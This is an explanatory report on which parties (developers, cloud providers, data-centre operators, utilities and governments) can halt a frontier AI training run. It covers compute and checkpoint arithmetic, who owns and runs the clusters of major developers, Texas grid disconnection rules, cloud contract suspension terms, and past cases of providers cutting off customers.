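# Who can halt a frontier AI training run: developers, cloud providers, data-centre operators and governments

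## What a training run depends on, and what it means to halt one

To train an AI model, a company runs a program that gives the model text, images or practice tasks, measures how far its outputs fall short, and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The company that designs and controls the model is the developer. The chips are often in a building run by another company, the data-centre operator. The developer often rents the chips over a network from a cloud provider, which may also be the data-centre operator. Governments have some authority over all of these companies.

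Developers, cloud providers, data-centre operators and governments might each want to stop a run or take a finished model out of use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving cloud providers a role in AI regulation, considers cases such as a developer that lacks a required licence or a system that spreads like a computer worm. What each party can do depends on which part of the infrastructure it controls. It also depends on what "stop" means, because a company can interrupt a run in seconds without ending it, and can end a run without withdrawing models already in service.

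### How long a run takes

Engineers count the computing power that goes into a model, its compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most 989 trillion of them a second in the 16-bit number format. No training run reaches that speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Meta got 38 to 43 per cent of the theoretical maximum out of 16,000 H100s when it trained Llama 3, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training spread over many machines and sites. At 40 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 H100s delivers

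100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days.

That total is roughly the size of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, lists it as the largest known training run, though its figure for the run's size rests on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, whereas the example above uses 351 million H100-hours. At the lower figure, the same cluster would finish in about 102 days. The difference could mean that xAI got about 57 per cent of its chips' peak speed, that it did part of the work in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast, or that one of the estimates is wrong.

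For newer models, the only compute figures are guesses. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, first put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 10²⁷ FLOP and then revised that to perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, another outside commentator, assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ for what is "probably Mythos 5" in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. A run of that size would take the example cluster 380 days, which is likely longer than any developer would wait. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer that started later would have better chips and algorithms. Developers can shorten a run by using more chips, a faster number format, or several clusters for one model. A commenter under Greenblatt's post reckons that 200,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic could do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Anyone who wants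 to intervene therefore has months to do so, though a run spread over several sites may require several interventions.

### The layers, from the power supply up

A training run ultimately depends on electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. In its Grok 4 estimate, Epoch AI multiplies this by about 2 for the other hardware around the chip and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then takes three quarters of the result as the average draw. By that method, the example cluster needs about 128 megawatts continuously. Cutting the supply stops everything on the site at once, including any unrelated customers' work, unless the site has its own generators. Colossus, the data centre where xAI trained Grok 4, appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time, so a grid company might not have been able to stop the run by disconnecting it.

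A training run also depends on the building, including its cooling, external network cables and locked doors. Without cooling, the chips slow down and then shut off to prevent damage. If the operator cuts the external cables, remote staff and customers lose access, but a job that reads its data from local storage may continue.

The chips and the network between them form the cluster itself. Usually all the chips work in lockstep, so one dead chip stalls the rest. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this design worked badly on about 100,000 chips at Meta, because failures were frequent and recovery was slow. The paper's remedy is to split the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that when a fault stops one group, the others keep training. As such designs improve, disabling a few racks becomes less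 effective. To halt a run at this layer, someone has to disable most of the cluster, or the network that joins it, and keep the engineers from replacing the lost hardware.

The cloud provider's management software runs above the hardware and assigns machines to customers' accounts. The provider can use it to shut down one customer's machines without affecting those of other customers. Heim and colleagues call this enforcement, which they define as restricting or limiting a customer's access to compute. The provider doesn't need to read the customer's code or data to do this, but it does need to know which account to act on, and how much it can tell about a customer's work is disputed. Suspending an account may also lock the developer out of files stored with the provider.

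The developer's job scheduler is the program that starts a training job, assigns it to machines and stops it. Halting a run through the scheduler is the least disruptive method, because the developer can save everything first. Such halts are also routine. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its engineers and automated maintenance deliberately interrupted the job 47 times in 54 days of training, for reasons such as updating firmware or changing the dataset.

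The weights are at the top, and they are stored as a file. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one ordinary drive. Shutting down a cluster doesn't affect copies stored elsewhere, and anyone who holds a copy can run it on suitable chips. Compressed to one byte per weight, the model fits into the memory of a single server with eight H100s, although Meta needed some 16,000 to train it. Nesov guesses that the largest models of 2026 have around ten trillion weights, and even those would fit into a rack or two of newer Nvidia machines. Withholding chips is therefore an effective way to stop training, but it does little to stop somebody from running an existing model, at least for a small number of users.

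### Checkpoints: why a halted run can resume

Machines on this scale fail often. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have a failure every half hour if each one failed every 50,000 hours on average. Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in those 54 days, about once every three hours, but Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training.

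It could do so because of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and everything else the job needs to continue as if it had not been interrupted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists those other items: the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, the current learning rate, the state of the random-number generators, the step count, and the job's position in its data. All chips have to restart from the same point in training. After a failure, engineers or their software find the fault, exclude or replace the broken part, and load the latest complete, uncorrupted checkpoint. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating such faults, describes this sequence in detail.

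The handbook advises saving every five to ten minutes on a cluster of 512 chips. If the same interval held for the 100,000 chips of the example, a sudden stop would destroy at most ten minutes of work, or about 17,000 chip-hours. That work would be worth about $33,000 at $2 per chip-hour, close to the rental price Epoch AI assumes. Leaving the chips idle for a day would cost $4.8 million. Almost all the expense of a halt therefore comes from idle time, and a developer with other work for the chips can avoid much of it.

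How a run is stopped makes some difference to how much progress is lost. To save time, developers increasingly keep their most frequent checkpoints in the machines' working memory, which is erased when the power fails. A power cut therefore sets the run back to the last checkpoint on disk, while an orderly stop through the scheduler loses nothing.

A run can also resume somewhere else. The developer needs a copy of the checkpoint, its code and data, and another large enough cluster, preferably with the same kind of chip. The handbook's design sends a second copy of each checkpoint to durable shared storage, which is good engineering and also makes a move easier. Spare capacity is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating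 AI compute at the end of 2025. But most of the rest is already in use by other customers, and much of it is in clusters too small for a frontier run. A developer that loses its cluster would more likely spend months negotiating for another than move the run quickly.

A run ends permanently only if every checkpoint is destroyed or the developer can't use any cluster capable of continuing it. A checkpoint from late in an unfinished run is already a working model, though a weaker one than the developer planned.

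### What an order to stop would reach

A developer uses its chips for several activities, and one can stop while the others continue. Pretraining is the long stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer's own staff, or automated agents working for them, run the model in internal use, and customers run it in public deployment. Running a finished model for either group is called inference.

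| Order | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Internal use | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one pretraining run | Stops | Continues on earlier models | Continues | Continues |
| Stop all training | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Withdraw a model from the public | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Bar new chips and data centres | Continues on existing chips | Continues on existing chips | Continues | Continues |

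A halt is harder to define for reinforcement learning, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides among three clusters: one runs the model to generate attempts, one scores them, and one updates the weights. Only the cluster that updates the weights can lose progress in a crash. The generating cluster loads the weights and can resume within a minute. Because it performs inference, a carelessly worded order against "training" might not cover it. Outside observers could also misclassify it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that clusters serving customers need constant internet traffic, while training clusters typically read data stored on site. A cluster that generates attempts for reinforcement learning runs a model but serves no customers, so it would seem to fit neither description.

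Orders that name a single run have a different weakness, because they leave the experiments that prepare the next run untouched. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newer model also doesn't always need a bigger final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the total with experiments included was probably higher. A rule that applied only to final runs above a certain size could have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

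Internal use is the easiest activity to overlook because it involves neither a training job nor a customer, but it affects the pace of development. Greenblatt guessed in April 2026 that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive and sped up overall AI progress by 15 to 20 per cent. If he is roughly right, a model that a government bars from sale can still help its developer build the next one.

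A ban on new chips or data centres would hold back later training runs without interrupting any already under way. At recent rates of growth, it would have a large effect quickly. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. If its capacity had been frozen at the 2023 level, OpenAI would have entered 2026 with about a tenth of the power it actually had, and an even smaller share of the computing, because newer chips do more per watt.

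### Four tests

A party can halt a run if it can see the run, has the technical means to stop it, is legally allowed to do so, and has a reason to.

Compute's physical nature helps with the first two. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Nobody can gather tens of thousands of advanced chips unnoticed, an owner can give chips to one user and refuse them to another, and anyone with access can count the chips and the hours they run. They also caution that better chips and algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute a given capability requires, so a party that can spot today's frontier run may not spot an equally capable one some years later.

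An organisation that can physically halt a run may have no legal right or motive to do so. An electricity company that supplies the example cluster would notice a customer drawing 128 megawatts. It might also notice the job starting and stopping, since Meta found that tens of thousands of chips can raise or lower their power draw at the same moment. It could cut the power by opening a switch, but it has contracted to deliver that power, can't tell a dangerous run from a harmless one, and would be cutting off one of its largest customers. The developer, by contrast, can see everything about the run, can stop it with one command and needs nobody's permission, but it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in finishing it.

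## Who owns and runs the clusters of the leading developers

A developer can always stop its own training run, but the less of the infrastructure it owns, the more other companies could stop the run too. As of late 2026, Google owns nearly everything its training runs need. SpaceXAI, formed early in the year when xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, owns its main sites. OpenAI leases infrastructure, often through an intermediary, and Anthropic buys capacity from at least five suppliers, several of which train competing models.

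Companies rarely disclose who controls the management software or the scheduler at a given site, so the entries for those layers are partly inferred from who owns the machines and who uses them.

| Layer | Google's own sites | SpaceXAI at Colossus | OpenAI at Abilene | Anthropic in rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Google | SpaceXAI | Crusoe, probably with Oracle | The supplier or its landlord |
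| Power and cooling on site | Google | SpaceXAI | Probably Crusoe | The supplier or its landlord |
| Management software | Google | SpaceXAI | Probably Oracle, at least in part | The supplier, unless Anthropic rents bare machines |
| Scheduler | Google | SpaceXAI, for its own runs | Probably OpenAI | Probably Anthropic |
| Weights | Google | SpaceXAI, for its own models | OpenAI | Anthropic |

### Google and SpaceXAI

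Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and installs them in its own data centres. It rents some of them out through Google Cloud, and its laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains the Gemini models on others. Google's management can therefore halt a Gemini run at any layer, and no landlord or cloud provider can do so against its wishes. The companies that manufacture TPUs could withhold future chips but cannot shut down the ones already running. Google still needs electricity and is subject to the law. A government that wanted to stop a Gemini run would have no second company to turn to if Google refused.

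SpaceXAI has a similar position at Colossus and Colossus II, its two large sites in and around Memphis, except that it rents capacity to a rival. In May 2026, SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II and had just agreed to rent capacity at both sites to Anthropic, according to its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic took over all of Colossus, the older site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. SpaceX may have rented it out partly because it mixes several types of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* argues that this made it a poor place to train new Grok models, though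 xAI did train Grok 4 there.

SpaceXAI is a developer, a data-centre operator and a cloud provider at the same site. It can cut off Anthropic's machines without affecting Grok, but anyone who cut the power to all of Colossus II would interrupt both companies' work.

Even SpaceXAI doesn't own every building it uses. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, a collection of site records, lists about 12,400 SpaceXAI chips at an Atlanta site that carries the name of QTS, a data-centre landlord. The site matters little for frontier training because its chips are old models and there are fewer of them than Meta used for Llama 3.

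### OpenAI at Abilene

OpenAI's main operating site is a campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, the first in a programme of data centres called Stargate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the campus held chips equivalent to 1,019,000 H100s, with 824 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. Oracle confirmed in September that six of the buildings were running, and Epoch AI infers from satellite images and the pace of construction that the last two have since started up. If OpenAI used the whole campus for one training run at 40 per cent of peak speed, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over 14 days, compared with 146 days on 100,000 H100s. OpenAI is unlikely to do that because it also serves customers from Abilene, but such a run could finish before a party that needed weeks to get a court order could stop it.

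At least four companies have some control over the Abilene site. Lancium owns the campus and Crusoe developed the buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* describes Crusoe as the owner of the data centre and Oracle as the company that fills it with servers. Oracle has a 15-year lease, according to AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*, and owns the Nvidia chips. OpenAI uses the machines to train its models and run them for customers. Two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, helped finance the buildings but have no known part in running them.

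Published accounts differ on who operates the buildings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle operates them as part of its cloud business. Epoch AI treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not as the facility's operator, and AIM Research quotes an executive at Primary Digital Infrastructure who counts Crusoe among "operators". Most likely, Crusoe runs the power, cooling and outer doors, and Oracle runs the servers.

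An outage in early 2026 supports that reading. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that winter weather affected some of the liquid-cooling machinery, that buildings went offline for days, and that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe. Oracle would have little reason to blame Crusoe if Oracle ran the cooling itself. The outage also shows how much computing a building's operator can stop. Only two buildings were in service at the time, according to Epoch AI's timeline, so the fault may have stopped most or all of the computing on the campus, even though nobody had touched Oracle's servers or OpenAI's software.

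If Crusoe deliberately did the same, it would be acting against its own tenant, Oracle, and would stop everything in the building. Oracle could shut off particular machines instead. Only OpenAI can end one job and leave the next one running, and it is probably the only one of the three that knows for certain which job is which. Outsiders can see even less. Epoch AI finds large sites mainly by their cooling equipment, which is hard to hide from satellites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how it combines satellite images with permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. None of that shows whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

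OpenAI's other sites follow the same pattern, with different landlords. At Shackelford, 20 kilometres away, Vantage is developing the buildings and Oracle will again own the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus directly from SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. This is apparently the Ohio site that Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described in June as confirming OpenAI's move from building data centres to renting them. If OpenAI also installs and manages the machines there, it will have the role that Oracle has at Abilene, and no separate cloud provider will be able to cut it off.

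These plans change quickly. Oracle and OpenAI negotiated for months over expanding the Abilene campus, then gave up. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and tried to recruit Meta as a replacement, apparently to keep its competitor AMD's chips out of the new halls. Microsoft eventually took the site, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

### Renting whole machines

A cloud provider's power over a developer depends on what it rents out. In ordinary cloud computing, the provider runs a hypervisor on every server, a program that divides the server into virtual machines for customers to work in. The provider can pause, copy or delete a virtual machine from its own console, and it can see how much memory and processor time each one uses.

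Large AI customers often rent bare metal instead, meaning whole servers without the provider's software. The customer installs its own operating system and scheduler, so the provider can't see which programs are running or pause one of them. The provider usually keeps control of the management controller, a small separate computer on each server's circuit board that can switch the server off or wipe and reinstall it. It also keeps control of the network switches that connect the servers. With these it can still end a run within minutes, but the job will crash without saving a final checkpoint unless the provider warns the developer first.

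The provider also loses most of its evidence about what the customer is doing. It can still measure how much electricity each server draws and how much data crosses the network. From these together it may be able to tell that a large job is running, but not what the job is for. If the developer encrypts its disks and keeps the keys, the provider can't read the weights, even if it takes the servers back.

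A developer that leases a hall and installs its own servers also runs their management controllers and the network switches. The landlord controls the power, cooling and physical access, and can only shut everything off at once.

Oracle sells its large AI clusters as bare-metal machines, so OpenAI probably runs its own software at Abilene, although Epoch AI's record of the site names only the chips' owner and user. Anthropic may also be gaining more control over the clusters it uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, some of its TPU contracts are five-year equipment leases, and a company that leases equipment generally has more control over it than one that rents computing by the hour. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 also includes plans to set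 up its own data centres.

### Anthropic and its suppliers

For now, Anthropic depends on other companies' machines. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* lists minimum commitments of $114.5 billion to Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the machines. SpaceXAI may be its biggest supplier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that their May agreement was worth nearly $45 billion over three years. By October, additions and amendments had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion, according to the S-1 passage in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month from about December 2026, roughly twice what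 it spent each month on all its computing in the first half of the year.

No single supplier can therefore stop all of Anthropic's training, but each can stop whatever runs on its own machines. Amazon probably matters most for the largest runs, since Anthropic called it the "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" in April. Anthropic uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it has more practice than most developers in moving work between them. Moving work still requires free capacity at another supplier, and Anthropic has little. It reports in its S-1 that customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity.

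A supplier that withdrew capacity used only for serving customers could slow training indirectly. Anthropic said it would use the Colossus capacity mainly to relax usage limits for its paying customers, which suggests that no frontier run depends on it. But the S-1 describes Anthropic's computing as a single resource shared by all its activities. Serving customers accounted for about 27 per cent of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, and training, research and internal use made up most of the rest. If SpaceXAI withdrew the Colossus capacity, Anthropic would have to choose between turning customers away and taking chips from research.

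SpaceXAI could end the May agreement at fairly short notice. The agreement allowed either side to leave after 90 days, though the later amendments may have changed that. A frontier run can last longer than 90 days, so a developer training on such terms could lose its cluster partway through. Contracts may also let a provider suspend a customer much sooner for breaking the provider's rules.

### Suppliers who are also investors

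Many of these suppliers own part of the company they supply. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has promised up to $15 billion more on certain conditions. Its economic stake is about 9 per cent. Google and Microsoft are also investors. SoftBank is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and a SoftBank subsidiary is OpenAI's landlord for the 10-gigawatt campus.

Anthropic has largely prevented investors from influencing it by voting their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that a class of non-voting shares belongs mainly to "strategic business partners", which presumably include the cloud companies. A company that the founders control will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust without a financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Amazon could therefore hardly use shareholder votes to stop a training run. Its influence comes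 from the chips it supplies, the money it has yet to pay and the customers it brings.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud platforms, bill the users and keep a fee. These sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Any of the three could take Claude off its platform, and together they could cut off about half of Anthropic's revenue, without interrupting any training. Users could still buy access directly from Anthropic, if it had the capacity to serve them.

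A supplier in this position that halted its customer would lose rent and sales fees and reduce the value of the shares it holds. Amazon, which also had a part in the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, would lose in all three ways. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also build AI models and could benefit from a rival's trouble. Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud companies might favour their own models. A supplier's decision to cut off a developer on safety grounds would therefore look suspicious, even if the grounds were good. A supplier with a large stake might also keep a dangerous run going because it had so much to lose.

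If Anthropic voluntarily paused its training, it would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments. At $3.1 billion a month, the SpaceXAI capacity alone will cost about $100 million a day, whether or not the chips are used. This gives Anthropic a reason to find other work for the chips during a pause, and it makes the supplier fairly indifferent to whether Anthropic pauses.

### Where the capacity is

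*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, argues that a government can most easily enforce its orders on machines within its borders. Enforcement abroad is difficult, the paper adds, and other states may contest it. To find out which countries have this advantage, the paper lists the cloud regions (groups of linked data centres in one area) of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as of October 2023. These six companies make up the great majority of the public cloud market.

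The researchers found 187 public cloud regions in 39 countries, while most countries had none. Of these regions, 101 offered AI chips, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States, almost as many between them as in the rest of the world. The newest chips were far more concentrated. Eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, and China had none because American export controls kept the chip out. The researchers call the few countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those with older chips, better suited to running finished models, the "Compute South".

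The census is three years old, and its gaps matter more now than they did then. It left out Google's TPUs and all private clusters, and Oracle wasn't among the six companies it covered. It counted a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands. Ten expert interviews supplemented the count, and the interviewees generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type than foreign ones. The sites that have opened since seem to have reinforced the American lead. Abilene and the two Colossus sites are in the United States, as are the companies that own their chips.

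The US government can therefore give orders to the developer, the chip owner and the building's operator at each of these places. A country in the Compute South has much less control. It could order local data centres to stop running a model, but the developer could serve the same users from abroad unless the government also blocked the connection.

### Cutting the power in Texas

Texas requires its utilities to be able to physically disconnect large new data centres. Senate Bill 6 (*S.B. No. 6*), passed by the Texas Legislature in 2025, requires each utility to develop a protocol for cutting off large customers during "firm load shed", the stage of a grid emergency at which supply no longer covers demand and utilities cut off customers who haven't agreed to it. The utility must install any equipment needed for this before it connects those customers.

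The rule covers sites that connected after 31 December 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural-gas facilities. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, it applies to loads of 75 megawatts or more. The provision itself gives no figure and refers to customers connected at transmission voltage, the high voltage used by long-distance lines. The Act does use 75 megawatts as the threshold for other duties. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 128 megawatts, is well above that threshold.

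Disconnection is the last of several measures. Before an expected emergency, the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), can pay large customers that have volunteered to reduce their demand, and must give them at least 24 hours' notice. If the emergency comes and ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have utilities order large customers with backup generators to switch to them or cut their demand. Utilities start disconnecting customers only if that isn't enough. Even then, they must confer with the customer as far as is feasible, so a developer may get time to save a checkpoint.

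Such a cut interrupts a training run, which can resume from its last checkpoint when the power comes back. The Act permits the cut only to relieve a shortage of electricity on the grid, so an official who wanted to use the same equipment to stop a dangerous run would need other legal authority. Still, the Act removes one practical obstacle, since the switch will already be there and the utility will have a procedure for using it.

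The rule may not cover older sites. The first two buildings at Abilene were running by the end of December 2025, on a substation that dates from 2022. The other six opened in 2026, and the campus's second, much larger substation was still unfinished in January. Whether the rule covers them depends on when Texas considers the campus to have been connected to the grid.

A site whose backup generators cover at least half its demand can comply with ERCOT's order by starting them, and keep training on whatever power they supply. Abilene has its own gas turbines. The rules apply to customers that ask for a grid connection, so they don't cover a data centre that never connects. Such sites may become common. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation that would serve American data centres directly, about 215 times what the computing equipment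 at Abilene uses.

A developer that generates its own power still depends partly on outsiders. Turbines need fuel, which a pipeline company could cut off, and air-pollution permits, which give environmental regulators some influence. But the data-centre operator, or the developer itself, then has direct control over the power supply.

### Limits on new sites

States have also begun to restrict planned data centres, though these measures don't interrupt training runs in progress. New York has imposed a one-year moratorium on sites of 50 megawatts or more, and Texas has paused grid approvals, according to a Reuters factbox of 5 November 2026.

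New York's 50-megawatt threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. By the method Epoch AI used in its Grok 4 estimate, 50 megawatts can power about 30,000 H100s at full draw, nearly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3, but is only about 3 per cent of the capacity at Abilene. A developer could stay below the limit by spreading a run over several smaller sites, which would slow it somewhat, or could build in another state. Local bans have the same weakness. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres but already has one of the seven American Stargate sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

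The Texas pause could affect more capacity, because many large projects are in the state. The delay will depend partly on how many of them can run without grid power. A long pause would give developers another reason to buy their own turbines.

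## When cloud providers have cut off customers

A cloud provider's right to shut down a customer's machines depends first on their contract. The standard terms of the three largest cloud companies give them wide powers to suspend service, but OpenAI's contract with one of its suppliers gives that supplier very few.

### The standard terms

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has some of the broadest powers. Under its customer agreement, AWS (2026) may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else, could expose Amazon or others to liability, or materially breaches the agreement. It can keep charging fees during the suspension. It can also end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Training a dangerous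 model might count as a security risk to others, although the clause seems aimed at hacking.

A version of Google Cloud's terms that predates a September 2026 revision gives customers 24 hours to fix a breach of its usage policy before Google suspends them. Google can act immediately to protect its infrastructure or other customers, to comply with the law, or to stop certain prohibited uses, including export control violations. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the September revision also lets Google terminate a contract immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer can't fix a serious breach.

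Microsoft is more restrained in its online subscription agreement, which dates from 2019. It promises to suspend only as much of the service as necessary, for only as long as the problem lasts, and to give notice unless it believes it must act immediately. A customer that hasn't fully dealt with the problem after 60 days can lose its subscription and data.

A customer wrongly cut off could recover little under any of these terms. All three companies exclude lost profits and generally limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. AWS also rejects liability for its services being unavailable.

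For a developer cut off during a training run, the greater risk would be losing its checkpoints. AWS normally lets former customers retrieve their data for 30 days if they have paid their bills, but it doesn't promise this when it closes an account for cause or at a government's request. A developer that kept its only checkpoints on AWS might have to restart the run from the beginning.

### What OpenAI agreed with CoreWeave

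Cloud providers' standard terms probably don't govern the largest AI deals. Google's, for instance, don't apply to customers that have signed a separate contract. Most of those contracts are unpublished and may differ considerably from the standard terms and from each other.

One exception is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which covers bare-metal machines. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI chips, filed it with the US securities regulator, leaving out passages it considered confidential. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is also on file there.

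CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's service "at any time for any reason", with a few exceptions. It can suspend service if a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it to, or if an agency that oversees CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. It can also do so for outages that both companies have agreed on, events outside its control and, apparently, unpaid bills. OpenAI has to follow CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, but violating it isn't one of the exceptions. An informal government request wouldn't be enough, and an order addressed only to OpenAI might not be either.

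If CoreWeave receives a binding order, it must tell OpenAI immediately, unless the law forbids that, and restore service as soon as it can. If the order comes from a court or law enforcement, CoreWeave must also help OpenAI challenge it. OpenAI doesn't pay for the lost time unless its own breach of contract was the sole cause. A government that stopped a run this way could therefore cost CoreWeave a lot of money even if neither company had broken the contract.

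CoreWeave would take a much larger risk by halting a run on its own judgement. The contract caps most damages and excludes lost revenue, but neither limit applies to willful misconduct. A court might well treat a deliberate shutdown without a legal order as willful misconduct, even if CoreWeave sincerely believed the run was dangerous.

CoreWeave would also have trouble finding out, because it may not look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it to, and it may collect statistics only about its own service, such as uptime, error rates and how much capacity is in use. The confidentiality clause covers anything CoreWeave learns by observation, so it generally can't report a suspicion to a government unless that government compels it to.

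Anthropic has much less protection at SpaceX's Colossus sites, because either company could end their May agreement on 90 days' notice. Musk soon described the agreement differently, as a 180-day lease after which the 90-day notice period would apply. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* contrasts this with the three-year commitment analysts had assumed. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*, Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computing power back if supply became "super tight", but would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

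Unless later amendments changed this, SpaceX can take back the capacity without alleging any danger or breach. Ordinary commercial notice may therefore be the easiest legal way for a provider that can wait three months to stop a customer's run.

### Three customers that lost service

No cloud provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier training run. It could have happened in private, since contracts like CoreWeave's are confidential. The known cutoffs all involve other kinds of customers.

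On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account just before midnight the next day, because Parler wasn't removing enough posts that incited violence. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples over the preceding weeks. Other users could read these posts, so Amazon didn't have to inspect Parler's servers to find them.

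Parler went offline and sued Amazon, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules and that the contract then allowed Amazon to act immediately. Amazon had offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move, but Parler had trouble finding another host. It returned in mid-February with a smaller provider, after about five weeks offline, even though a social network runs on ordinary servers, which are far easier to replace than a cluster of AI chips.

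On 22 July 2025, Microsoft cut off the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, four days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara. Nayara said it received no warning. It moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the accounts about eight days after cutting them off, before the court had ruled on the merits.

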